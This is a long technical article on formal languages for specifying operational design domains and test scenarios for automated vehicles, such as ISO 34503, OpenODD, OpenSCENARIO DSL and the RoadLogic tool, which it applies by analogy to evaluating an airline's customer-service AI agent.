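# Formal languages for specifying the deployment conditions and test distributions of AI agents

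## Why a test result needs a statement of the conditions it covers

A formal specification of test conditions describes, in machine-readable form, the circumstances in which a system should work and the situations in which its developers have tested it. Some specifications also give the frequency of each situation. Engineers of automated vehicles have been developing languages for this purpose since the 2010s, and the industry has adopted some as standards. Developers of AI agents need similar languages. An AI agent uses a language model to pursue a task over several steps, calling tools such as a booking database or a payment service and acting on the results.

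Suppose an airline builds an AI agent for customer service that reads a customer's message, looks up the booking, and can change flights or pay refunds. Before launch, the airline runs an evaluation, which is a set of tests with a rule for scoring them, and the agent passes 950 of the 1,000 tests. A manager would need to know a good deal about those tests to justify expecting about one customer in twenty to have a bad experience, though a manager who sees "95 per cent" will probably expect that anyway.

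### What a pass rate leaves open

Each of those tests is a test case. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) defines a test case for vehicles as a scenario plus one or more evaluation criteria, and the same definition works for AI agents. A scenario describes a situation and how it unfolds, including the other parties in it. In one scenario for the airline, a customer with a non-refundable ticket might want a refund after the airline moved the flight by six hours. The criterion might be that the booking system shows a full refund when the conversation ends. The test runs in a simulator, which is software that stands in for the surroundings of the system under test. Here the simulator provides a copy of the booking system and plays the customer, perhaps with a second language model.

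Surroundings matter more when testing an agent than when testing a bare language model. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) compare testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions, in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*. They also note that agents behave probabilistically, so the same test case can pass on one run and fail on the next. Some evaluations count a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in several attempts, while others require it to succeed every time. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 63 per cent of single attempts will score about 95 per cent under the first rule with three attempts.

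Even if the airline ran each test case once, which removes this ambiguity, the mix of cases can still mislead. Suppose 900 of the cases are routine requests, such as a change of seat, and 100 concern cancelled or badly delayed flights. The agent passes 891 of the routine cases (99 per cent) and 59 of the disruption cases (59 per cent), or 95 per cent overall. Then a storm closes two airports, and half of that week's customers write about disrupted flights. If the agent does as well on each kind of request as it did in testing, its success rate will fall to 79 per cent (0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 59), even though nobody made a mistake in the testing and the agent has not changed.

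The storm changed the relative frequency of the conditions. The test distribution is how often each condition occurs among the test cases, 90 to 10 in this example. The deployment distribution is how often each occurs in real use, 50 to 50 in the week of the storm. If sᵢ is the agent's success rate under condition i, qᵢ is that condition's share of the test cases and pᵢ is its share of real use, then the evaluation measures Σ qᵢsᵢ, while the airline's customers experience Σ pᵢsᵢ. The two sums are certain to agree only if the shares are the same or the agent does equally well under every condition, and the second is not a safe assumption. Using the same sᵢ in both sums is also correct only if the agent does as well with a real stranded passenger as with a simulated one, and a language model playing a passenger may well be more patient.

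So the manager needs answers to three separate questions.

- **Which conditions are allowed?** The airline may have built the agent for single travellers and never intended it to handle group bookings. Vehicle engineers call the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. A failure on a group booking means one thing if group bookings belong to that set and something else if they do not.
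- **Which conditions did the tests exercise?** If no test case involved a child travelling alone, the 95 per cent contains no information about such children. Coverage is the share of a stated list of conditions that the tests have exercised, and nobody can compute it without the list.
- **How often does each condition occur in use?** A list of allowed conditions gives no frequencies, and neither does a record of which ones the tests reached.

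The airline could test every allowed condition once and still get the frequencies wrong. It could also match the frequencies by drawing test cases at random from last year's conversations, and still miss conditions that matter. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a child stranded overnight, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such case.

### From miles driven to described situations

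Vehicle engineers met this problem early because the events they care most about are extremely rare. The obvious way to test a self-driving car is to drive it on public roads and count the crashes. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, worked out how much driving that would take. American drivers at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has probability R of getting through any one mile without a fatal crash, it has probability Rⁿ of getting through n miles. To claim with confidence C that the car is at least that reliable, after a run with no deaths at all, its maker needs 1 − Rⁿ = C, and therefore

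n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C at 95 per cent and R set to the human rate, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the lower bound, which assumes a car that never kills anyone. To estimate a fatality rate near the human one to within 20 per cent, the testers would have to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. Their argument is much weaker for more common events such as injuries and crashes, for which a few million failure-free miles would be enough by the same calculation.

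Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. For deaths alone, it has too few miles to show a statistically significant difference. It pools the miles of many software versions because splitting them would leave too little data on each. It uses other methods to decide whether a new version is fit for release, since the miles accumulate only afterwards.

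Results from real driving also need a statement of conditions, as Waymo's figures show. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A fleet could therefore improve its record by moving cars from San Francisco to Phoenix, without driving any better. To account for this, Waymo adjusts the human benchmark to match the areas where its cars do most of their driving. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. The comparison does not cover snow, because none of Waymo's current cities gets appreciable snow.

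Engineers settled instead on choosing the test situations deliberately. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) rejected validation by distance as economically unacceptable for highly automated cars and proposed to "purposefully vary" the scenarios. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) date the field's turn to scenario-based testing to 2017. Most of this testing happens in simulators, where engineers can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like without harming anyone, and can run a thousand near-collisions in the time a test fleet might take to meet one.

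Scenario-based testing lets engineers test rare events without waiting for them to occur, but it requires an explicit description of the conditions. A car on public roads meets conditions at their natural frequencies, at least for those roads and those hours, without anybody having to write the frequencies down. Scenarios that engineers choose themselves don't preserve those frequencies. A pass rate over a thousand chosen near-collisions is useful for finding faults, but engineers can't convert it into a crash rate without data from another source on how often near-collisions occur.

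### One manoeuvre at four levels of detail

Menzel and colleagues found that different stages of the work place incompatible demands on how detailed a description should be. Experts who discuss hazards need sentences they can read, engineers who write technical requirements need ranges of physical values, and a test rig needs one exact value for everything. Menzel and colleagues therefore proposed describing the same situation at three levels, called functional, logical and concrete. They developed these levels in discussion with members of PEGASUS, a German research project, funded by the economics ministry, that refined the scenario-based approach to testing automated vehicles. A fourth level, the abstract scenario, sits between functional and logical. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) dates its first definition to 2021. The ISO standard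 *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Vocabulary* (2022) contains all four levels.

In a cut-in, for example, another vehicle moves from a neighbouring lane to just in front of the car under test (the "ego vehicle").

The **functional scenario** is a sentence in ordinary language: "On a motorway, a lorry cuts in sharply in front of the ego vehicle." Anyone can read and debate it. It generally contains no physical values, so two engineers may disagree about whether a given recording shows a "sharp" cut-in.

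The **abstract scenario** turns the sentence into constraints that software can check. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of the documentation for the industry's OpenSCENARIO standard, gives "an aggressive cut-in by a large vehicle" as an example. The constraints might be that the other vehicle is more than ten metres long, that it starts in a lane next to the ego vehicle's, that it ends in the same lane and ahead, and that the gap when it crosses the lane marking is shorter than the distance the ego vehicle covers in one second. The last constraint defines "sharply". The constraints do not fix the lorry's speed or the side it comes from, so very different runs can satisfy them, and a program has to find such runs. An abstract scenario may also include numbers. According to Neurohr and colleagues, it differs from other levels in that the author states what must be true of a run and leaves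 open how to produce it.

The **logical scenario** lists the quantities that may vary and gives each a range. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) describes a suitable set, including the other vehicle's starting lane, the speeds, the distance that triggers the lane change and the distance travelled during it. An engineer might let the lorry start on the left or the right, at 30 to 50 km/h, with the ego vehicle at 40 to 60 km/h, a trigger distance of 5 to 40 metres and a lane change 20 to 80 metres long. Menzel and colleagues allow each range to have a probability distribution, which is one way to include the frequencies of real use in the description.

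Even this small scenario contains 2,800 possible tests if the speeds vary in steps of 5 km/h, the trigger distance in steps of 5 metres and the length of the lane change in steps of 10 metres. Halving every step raises the number to 31,590. A report that an engineer "tested the cut-in scenario" could mean that the engineer ran one of these tests, all of them, or any number in between.

The **concrete scenario** fixes every value. The lorry starts on the left at 45 km/h, the ego vehicle drives at 55 km/h, and the lane change begins at a distance of 10 metres and takes 50 metres. If even one value is missing, ASAM's documentation classes the scenario as logical. Only a concrete scenario can run, and it becomes a test case once the engineer adds the expected behaviour, such as the ego vehicle braking and not touching the lorry.

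*The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) takes concrete scenarios from recorded motorway traffic, guided by a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. It identifies 136 cut-ins, eight of which start at a distance of less than 5 metres, and 38 cases in which the vehicle ahead brakes. The hardest braking in those 38 cases was 3.3 m/s², while the regulation specifies 6 m/s². A test set taken only from these recordings would have been realistic but would not have covered braking as hard as the regulation specifies.

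Neurohr and colleagues noticed that the original definition of a concrete scenario does not settle whether such a scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the entire course of events. If the lorry's driver reacts when the ego vehicle brakes, the same starting conditions will produce different runs with different cars. They therefore distinguish the specification before a run from the full record of what happened in it. The record may stay close to the specification for the few seconds of a motorway cut-in, but in a conversation it diverges almost at once, because the customer's second message depends on the agent's first reply.

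Unlike the carmakers, the airline can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight without needing a road. But nobody can tell from the number of conversations what they contained, and the airline has no ready equivalent of lanes, speeds and distances for describing them. Can developers specify allowed conditions, families of test cases and frequencies of use precisely enough for an outsider to check what an evaluation covered, when the software agent's environment consists of language, tools and people?

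## The operational design domain: stating which conditions are allowed

The usual definition of the operational design domain comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sets out the levels of driving automation. J3016 defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", including limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A car that wasn't designed for snow is therefore outside its domain in snow, even if it can cope with it.

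Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, criticizes SAE for never explaining what an "operating condition" or a "restriction" is. Two teams could accept SAE's definition and still build for different conditions. To prevent this, engineers need an agreed vocabulary for conditions and rules for what a statement in that vocabulary includes.

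### An agreed list of attributes

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) supplies the vocabulary as a taxonomy, an agreed list of attributes and their possible values, with three top-level groups. Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as roads, junctions and tunnels. It includes traffic lights and movable bridges, even though they change. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity, such as a satellite positioning signal. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself. The standard is mainly for vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions (SAE levels 3 and 4), because a level 5 vehicle could by definition operate everywhere.

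ISO built on PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a British document whose technical author was Khastgir. The British Standards Institution (BSI) withdrew that version in March 2025, and its *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is a guide to applying the ISO standard. The 2020 text is still useful for its worked examples. One describes a trial vehicle at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The vehicle's domain allowed paths shared with pedestrians and cyclists, wind up to 15 metres per second, rain up to 10 millimetres per hour, and light or moderate snow. It allowed cracks in the surface but not potholes.

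Developers can choose how much detail to give, but a general term commits them to every condition it covers. PAS 1883 lists five kinds of roundabout, from mini to large, each with or without traffic signals, so a developer who writes only "roundabouts" has committed to handling all ten combinations.

### The domain, the target and the present moment

People confuse "operational design domain" with three similar-sounding terms. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, lists two of them as synonyms. Suppose a storm over the Olympic Park brings 14 millimetres of rain per hour.

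| Term | What it describes | In the park |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | The conditions that can occur | Every combination of path, weather and traffic |
| Operational design domain | The conditions for which engineers designed this vehicle | Shared paths, rain up to 10 mm/h, and so on |
| Target operational domain | The conditions in the place where the vehicle is to work | The park in all its weather, including storms |
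| Current operational domain | The conditions around the vehicle now | A shared path, 14 mm/h of rain |

During the storm, the vehicle is in its target domain but outside its design domain. ISO isn't entirely consistent about how the two should relate. It says the target domain will often be larger, but also that the design domain of any vehicle working there can be expected to contain all of it. The first statement is probably a description of practice and the second a requirement. Where the target domain is larger, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk, such as a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a safe stop when it leaves its design domain.

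Engineers can check before deployment whether a vehicle suits a place by comparing its design domain with a description of the place in the same vocabulary. ASAM, the industry association behind OpenSCENARIO, gives an example in its early concept paper for a domain language. The description of a city includes dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow. The vehicle's design domain allows at most medium traffic and excludes cyclists, fog and snow, so the vehicle may not drive itself there. The descriptions also give different speeds, 60 km/h for the city and 50 km/h for the vehicle. ASAM explains that this difference need not matter, because the city's figure is the speed of other traffic, which the vehicle must be able to cope with but need not reach. A program that only compared the two numbers would wrongly report a mismatch.

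A domain also differs from a scenario, which describes specific events. The domain can include cyclists, but a cyclist who swerves left as the vehicle approaches belongs to a scenario. ISO wants engineers to derive test scenarios from the domain and to compare the finished test set with it. It also wants some tests from outside the domain, to make sure the system is not misused in conditions it was not designed for.

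### What silence means

A description needs both the terms in a taxonomy and rules for combining them. ASAM published version 1.0.0 of its standard for this, OpenODD, in April 2025. According to ASAM (2025), the standard specifies how to represent a taxonomy and how to write modular rules that include or exclude conditions. It can express all four kinds of domain in the table above. Users can write a description in YAML (a plain-text format of indented names and values), in a spreadsheet, or in OpenSCENARIO DSL, ASAM's language for writing scenarios. Software can translate between these formats.

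No description will list every attribute, so a reader needs to know how to treat the ones left out. ASAM's concept paper distinguishes a restrictive mode, in which anything unlisted is outside the domain, from a permissive mode, in which anything unlisted is inside the domain provided that the taxonomy contains it.

Take a toy taxonomy with three attributes: road (motorway, rural road or city street), light (day or night) and rain (none, light or heavy). It can express 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 conditions. Now take this description:

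```
allow  road:  motorway
allow  light: day
allow  rain:  none, light
forbid rain:  heavy
```

| Condition | Restrictive mode | Permissive mode |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, day, light rain | inside | inside |
| City street, night, no rain | outside | inside |
| Motorway, day, heavy rain | outside | outside |
| Conditions inside, out of 18 | 2 | 12 |

Depending on the mode, the same four lines describe either a cautious motorway system or a car that can go anywhere except in heavy rain. The "forbid" line has no effect in restrictive mode, because heavy rain would be excluded anyway, and the three "allow" lines have no effect in permissive mode. Someone who receives the description without its mode can't tell which system it describes.

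Omitting a condition can cause problems in either mode. If the author deletes the line about light, a restrictive description allows neither day nor night, so the domain is empty. ASAM points out that a permissive description that omits lane width would admit lanes 1.5 metres wide, which few cars could use. It therefore advises authors to state numerical ranges in both modes.

The modes also give different results when the taxonomy grows. If a later version adds "cloudburst" to the values for rain, a restrictive description still excludes cloudbursts, but a permissive one starts to include them, even though nobody has changed the description or the car. A permissive description is therefore incomplete without the version number of its taxonomy.

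ASAM's concept paper recommends restrictive mode as the general setting, partly because engineers are unlikely to have "specifically designed" a system for something they did not foresee. That seems right for any system where a mistake could have serious consequences, though it makes descriptions longer. Shakeri instead takes permissive mode as a basic assumption, so a description that doesn't mention road types allows all of them. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the concept to farm machinery, notes that a description can also set the mode separately for each attribute.

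### The domain as a formula

Shakeri's own contribution is to say in mathematical terms what kind of object a domain is. Let the taxonomy have n attributes, and let Dᵢ be the set of values that attribute i can take. A condition x is a list of n values, one for each attribute. The operational domain is the set of all such lists, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ. A specification φ is a logical formula built from simple comparisons, such as "road = motorway" or "speed < 60", with "and" and "not". (These two are enough to express "or" as well.) The operational design domain is then

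{ x ∈ D₁ × … × Dₙ : φ(x) is true }.

The current condition is inside the domain if and only if it satisfies the formula. A formula of a few lines can describe an infinite set of conditions, which is necessary when an attribute such as speed can take any value in a range.

The two modes are two ways of turning a text into a formula. In permissive mode, the toy description becomes "rain ≠ heavy", and in restrictive mode it becomes "road = motorway and light = day and (rain = none or rain = light)".

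Shakeri gives the example of a system that may operate on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, "up to speed of 60 km/h", and writes the speed condition as speed < 60. At exactly 60 km/h, the car is inside the domain according to the sentence but outside it according to the formula. The slip hardly matters in an illustration, but it shows a benefit of formal notation: the writer has to choose between < and ≤, and a reader can see the choice.

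### How a program checks a description

A formula can also go to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of logical statements all true at once. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates a description from YAML into SMT-LIB, the input language of many solvers, and passes it to the solver Z3. Engineers previously did this translation by hand, which was slow and error-prone.

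Their example is a parking assistant, and its description has three modules. The first lists supported conditions: the parking space is more than 12 metres long and lies on a curve. The second lists unsupported conditions: the surface has puddles or snow, and the space is on the hard shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The third combines them, requiring the supported conditions and ruling out the unsupported ones:

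(length > 12 and curve) and not ((puddle or snow) and (shoulder or partly in lane)).

To check a particular situation, the tool goes through these steps.

1. It parses the YAML description and writes each module as a function in SMT-LIB that is either true or false.
2. It parses a second YAML file, which holds the current condition: the space is 13 metres long, on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder. Each value becomes an assertion, which is a statement that the solver must treat as true.
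3. It adds one more assertion, that the combined module is true, and asks Z3 whether all the assertions can hold together.
4. Z3 answers SAT (satisfiable) if they can and UNSAT if they cannot.

Here the space is long enough and on a curve, so the supported module is true. It is also snowy and on the shoulder, so the unsupported module is true as well, which makes the combination false. Z3 returns UNSAT, meaning the situation is outside the domain. If the user asserts only the supported module, Z3 returns SAT, which helps locate the rule responsible.

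The other check leaves out the current condition, so Z3 can choose any values, and tests whether the description allows any situation at all. The parking assistant's description does, for example a dry space of 13 metres on a curve. If a colleague added a rule that spaces must be shorter than 10 metres, no length could satisfy both length rules and Z3 would return UNSAT. This check should come first, because a contradictory description makes every situation appear to be outside the domain. It is also weak, because a description that rules out all motorways by mistake will pass as long as it still allows a single car park.

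Rafie and colleagues compared the tool's translations with the expected output in 145 unit tests. They also ran it on up to 5,000 current conditions, against a small description and one with 1,000 variables, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of conditions. These results support the claim that the translation is faithful and fast enough to use, although the tool does not yet fully follow OpenODD's version of YAML. The tests do not check whether the description is right for the vehicle. In the parking example, the generated code treats the surface as text and excludes only "puddle" and "snow_covered". If a sensor reported "black_ice", the unsupported module would be false and Z3 would place an icy hard shoulder inside the domain. A reader has to work out from the formula that the description is this permissive about surfaces.

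### Typed templates and boundaries from data

Some mistakes can be caught earlier, while the author is still writing the description. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) expresses the ISO taxonomy as templates in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. Each attribute in a template has a type and, where it makes sense, a range. For instance, Pkl rejects any lane width outside the range of 2.7 to 3.2 metres. The direction of travel has no default value, so an author who forgets to choose left or right gets an error. Pkl can export the result as YAML or JSON.

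Skoglund and colleagues call their descriptions restrictive because the writer must specify parameters explicitly. But their templates also contain defaults. If the writer does not mention lane width, the template fills in 2.7 metres. This is a third way to handle an omitted parameter, and a reader of the exported file cannot tell whether someone considered the width or the template supplied it.

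All these methods assume that experts already know where the boundaries are. For a system whose limits depend on many interacting quantities they may not, and Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose to derive the boundaries from recorded conditions. They place a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each recorded condition that belongs in the domain. The bump αᵢ(x) is 1 at the recorded condition i and falls towards 0 with distance. The bumps combine into a single score,

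α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and a new condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. A condition that scores 0.5 from each of two neighbours and nothing from the rest gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the method shrinks the bump that contributes most, and repeats this until every such condition is safely below the threshold.

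Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on a case from aviation. The boundary can take any shape, so it can capture interactions between attributes without anyone having to think of them, but nobody can read the result as a list of rules. Recorded data also show only the conditions in which a system has operated. Because the domain is supposed to be designed, somebody still has to decide which of those conditions belong in it, although the method makes the consequences of that decision explicit.

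### Combinations, vague words and missing words

A checklist that marks each attribute "yes" or "no" cannot exclude a combination of conditions that are each allowed separately. PAS 1883 illustrates this weakness with rain and motorways, which may be acceptable separately but not together. Two road types and two kinds of weather make four combinations. A checklist can allow one, two or all four of them, but it cannot allow three and exclude only the rainy motorway. The formula "not (motorway and rain)" excludes only that combination. A formula can also make one limit depend on another condition, as in Khastgir's example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 miles per hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain.

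The languages can express dangerous combinations of conditions, but developers have to find those combinations themselves. A taxonomy of 50 attributes has 1,225 pairs, and an expert who writes exceptions by hand will think of only some of them. PAS 1883 calls for developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain with a strong breeze, but leaves them to identify the others. A solver can't detect a missing exception, because the description is still consistent without it.

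Vagueness seems easier to fix, because an author can replace a word with a number, but different documents can choose different numbers for the same word. ASAM's concept paper requires every condition to be either inside or outside the domain. PAS 1883 suggests that "heavy rain" should begin at 7.6 millimetres per hour, while ASAM's paper, in one of its examples, defines it as more than 5 millimetres per hour with drops over 1 millimetre across. Rain at 6 millimetres per hour with drops that large is therefore heavy under ASAM's definition but moderate under PAS 1883, so two descriptions that both exclude "heavy rain" may describe different domains.

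A numerical limit is ambiguous unless people also agree on how to measure the quantity. Suppose that rain falls at 60 millimetres per hour for five minutes and then stops. The average rate is 5 millimetres per hour over the full hour, which PAS 1883 classes as moderate, but 60 over the first five minutes, which it classes as violent. The Olympic Park vehicle, with its limit of 10, would be inside its domain by the first measure and outside by the second. For this reason PAS 1883 requires authors to state the period and the area over which they average. Meteorologists already have gauges for rain, but an airline that wanted to exclude "abusive customers" from its agent's domain would have to devise its own way to measure abuse.

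The most troublesome conditions are those the taxonomy doesn't name. Both ISO and ASAM accept that no list can be complete. ASAM requires only that a description be complete relative to its taxonomy, so that every listed attribute is classified as inside or outside the domain, and it lets writers add attributes. Restrictive mode is supposed to handle the remaining conditions by excluding anything the description doesn't mention.

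That works less well in a moving vehicle than in a written specification. For example, a police officer may stand at a junction and wave cars through a red light. PAS 1883 has attributes for junctions, signals and pedestrians, but none for a person whose gestures overrule a signal. A monitor that uses this taxonomy would record a junction, a red light and a pedestrian. If the domain allows all three, the formula is true and the monitor reports that the vehicle is inside its domain, even in restrictive mode. Restrictive mode can exclude values that the author left out, but the officer never appears as a value. Checking the formula does not reveal the missing attribute, so somebody has to notice it.

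### The same domain in different weeks

Even a perfectly written domain doesn't specify how often conditions occur, because its formula is equally true of a condition that arises every minute and one that arises once a decade. Christensen and colleagues merge repeated records of the same condition before they draw the boundary, so a thousand dry afternoons affect it no more than a single foggy one. They keep the number of visits only as supporting evidence.

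Whoever writes the domain could add the frequencies separately. ASAM's concept paper lists probability as an optional element of a domain language, and Skoglund and colleagues mention that Pkl could store probabilities but do not explore this. Without them, the airline's domain would be the same in the week of the storm as in any other week, because it includes both seat changes and cancelled flights.

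## Abstract scenarios: describing many test cases by constraints

Once engineers have specified a domain, they describe the events that can happen in it with a scenario description language, a formal language that lets software generate, run or recognise scenarios. OpenSCENARIO DSL is the industry's standard language for abstract scenarios, which constrain a run without prescribing it. ASAM (2026) released version 2.2.0 in March. ASAM also maintains a separate XML standard for scenarios that prescribe each movement precisely.

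Borchers, Koopmann and colleagues, in *TSC2CARLA*, trace OpenSCENARIO DSL to M-SDL, a language that the company Foretellix developed for its own testing tools. Foretellix's *Measurable Scenario Description Language Reference* (2020) describes scenarios as "abstract, parameterized, incomplete descriptions" from which a tool creates many concrete variants. OpenSCENARIO DSL has three operators for combining scenarios (serial, parallel and one_of), compared with ten in M-SDL. It also has a "cover" directive for recording which values the tests have reached.

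### Reading an overtake

The following description of an overtake comes from a 2026 paper on a tool called RoadLogic, slightly rearranged and adapted to the syntax of version 2.2.0.

```
scenario overtake:
    v1, v2: vehicle

    do parallel():
        v2.drive()
        serial:
            A: v1.drive() with:
                position([10m..20m], behind: v2, at: start)
                lane(same_as: v2, at: start)
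                lane(side_of: v2, side: left, at: end)
            B: v1.drive() with:
                position([1m..10m], ahead_of: v2, at: end)
            C: v1.drive() with:
                position([5m..10m], ahead_of: v2, at: end)
                lane(same_as: v2, at: end)
```

The first two lines name the scenario and its two actors, both vehicles. The word "do" introduces the behaviour. Under "parallel", v2 drives while v1 goes through three phases, which "serial" puts one after another. In phase A, v1 starts in the same lane as v2, 10 to 20 metres behind, and ends one lane to the left. Phase B ends when v1 is 1 to 10 metres ahead. Phase C ends when v1 is back in v2's lane, 5 to 10 metres ahead.

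The third operator, one_of, specifies alternatives. In an example from the standard, a car either brakes from 100 km/h to a standstill in its lane or changes lanes at 60 to 100 km/h, as it might to avoid an obstacle.

Every constraint in the overtake applies only at the start or end of a phase. According to ASAM's *8.9 Movement modifiers*, a constraint without "at" applies throughout the phase. An author who forgets this difference may allow unintended behavior. In ASAM's example, a car is stationary at the start of a phase and moving at 10 km/h at the end, but in between it may go faster than 10 km/h or even reverse.

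Ranges are similarly easy to misread. If the author writes "speed(speed: [30kph..70kph])", the tool picks one speed in that range and the car keeps to it for the whole phase. If the author writes "speed(speed_range: [30kph..70kph])", the car may speed up and slow down within the range, and the standard lets each tool decide how.

The overtake scenario doesn't specify the road, weather, speeds or vehicle types, so all of these can vary. An abstract scenario therefore treats omissions as a permissive domain description does. A logical scenario includes only what its author wrote down, which Borchers and colleagues consider a serious weakness when the domain is too large to list in full. ASAM adds that no finite set of logical scenarios can replace an abstract one, because the possible places, speeds and timings are endless and depend on each other.

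### A run either satisfies the description or does not

The standard defines the meaning of a description through traces. A trace is a record of the state of every actor at every moment of a run, in a simulator or on a real road. Each trace either satisfies the description or does not, and there are no degrees in between. In the part of the language that the overtake uses, the rules for a trace between times t and t′ are short:

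- "A, then B" holds if there is some moment t″ between t and t′ such that A holds from t to t″ and B holds from t″ to t′.
- "A in parallel with B" holds if both hold from t to t′. (This is the strict reading. By default, the standard requires parallel phases to start together but lets them end at different times.)
- "One of A and B" holds if at least one of them does.
- A constraint at the start must be true at t, and a constraint at the end must be true at t′.

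Suppose that v2 drives at a steady 10 metres per second and v1 at 14.

| Time | Position of v1 | Position of v2 | v1 relative to v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m, right lane | 14 m, right lane | 14 m behind |
| 1 s | 14 m, left lane | 24 m, right lane | 10 m behind |
| 4 s | 56 m, left lane | 54 m, right lane | 2 m ahead |
| 5 s | 70 m, right lane | 64 m, right lane | 6 m ahead |

This trace satisfies the description, with phase A ending at 1 second, B at 4 and C at 5. If v1 instead stays in the left lane until the seventh second, it will be 14 metres ahead when it moves back, and no choice of end times for the phases can satisfy phase C. That manoeuvre is outside the specified range, although most people would also call it an overtake, and it leaves more room for the overtaken vehicle.

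Because the rules apply to any trace, a tool can use the same text to search for runs that satisfy it and use them as tests, or to find the overtakes in recordings. Foretellix called the second use "passive mode", and ASAM lists decoding real driving data among the uses of its standard.

A trace can satisfy the description and still fail the test. ASAM's *7.6 Semantics* explains that testers can apply test criteria only to traces that satisfy the description, since other traces are outside its scope. If v2 is the car under test and accelerates whenever another car tries to pass, v1 may never get ahead. The trace then doesn't satisfy the description, and the run counts as neither a pass nor a failure. A tester who discards such runs without counting them will leave some of the car's worst driving out of the pass rate.

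### How RoadLogic turns a description into a simulation

The standard defines which traces are acceptable but provides no procedure for finding one. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first open-source tool that finds such traces for OpenSCENARIO DSL. Commercial tools such as Foretellix's already existed, but outsiders cannot inspect how they work.

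RoadLogic first translates the text into a symbolic automaton, a diagram of stages connected by arrows, where each arrow has a condition that must be true before the run can follow it. The overtake becomes a chain in which the run enters phase A if v1 is 10 to 20 metres behind v2 in the same lane, moves to B once v1 is to the left, moves to C once v1 is 1 to 10 metres ahead, and finishes once v1 is back in v2's lane, 5 to 10 metres ahead. Serial composition joins two chains end to end, one_of makes them alternative branches, and parallel composition creates a stage for every pair of stages, one from each chain.

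RoadLogic then searches for a plan. It divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time into steps of, for example, one second. At each step, every vehicle chooses exactly one combination of a speed change and a move of at most one lane. The tool writes this as a program for answer set programming, in which a solver looks for a consistent set of statements that obeys the facts and rules it is given. Some rules come from the automaton. Others come from general knowledge about driving and forbid vehicles to collide, leave the road, stop after setting off, or change lane in two consecutive steps. The solver, clingo, tries to reach the end of the automaton in a given number of steps and adds another step whenever it fails. The four rows of the table above could be part of such a plan.

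A plan on a grid is too coarse to drive, so RoadLogic converts it into a series of waypoints, each with a time limit. The motion planner FrenetiX then drives every vehicle from one waypoint to the next in a simulator. It repeatedly generates short candidate paths, discards those that are unsafe or physically impossible, and chooses the one with the lowest total penalty for faults such as abrupt steering or braking.

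Finally, a monitor checks the recorded trace against the automaton, because the simulated cars can't follow the plan exactly. They start from a standstill and need time to steer across a lane marking that the plan crosses in a single step. If the trace does not satisfy the description, RoadLogic discards it and makes a new plan.

### Seven descriptions, 420 attempts

Bartocci and colleagues tried the tool on seven descriptions: one car following another, a basic overtake and three variants of it, a lane change, and a car avoiding a parked vehicle. They used two strategies. In the first, they left all the choices to the solver and generated ten runs per description. In the second, they drew values such as the starting distance at random from the permitted ranges, fixed them before running the solver, and generated 50 runs per description.

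All 70 runs under the first strategy satisfied their descriptions. Most descriptions took minutes to process, and the simulation usually took longer than the planning. The exception was an overtake in which the slower car had to stay in its lane. It needed a longer plan with two successive lane changes, and the solver was the bottleneck.

Those 70 runs were also very similar to each other. To measure this, Bartocci and colleagues listed the grid cells that the vehicles occupied at any time during a run and compared two runs by

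similarity = (cells in both lists) / (cells in either list).

If two runs occupy 100 cells each and share 80 of them, they score 80/120, or about 0.67. A score near 1 means that the vehicles covered almost the same ground. Scores were high under the first strategy because clingo searches depth-first, so it usually finds the next plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. Ten runs may therefore be nearly identical until their final second.

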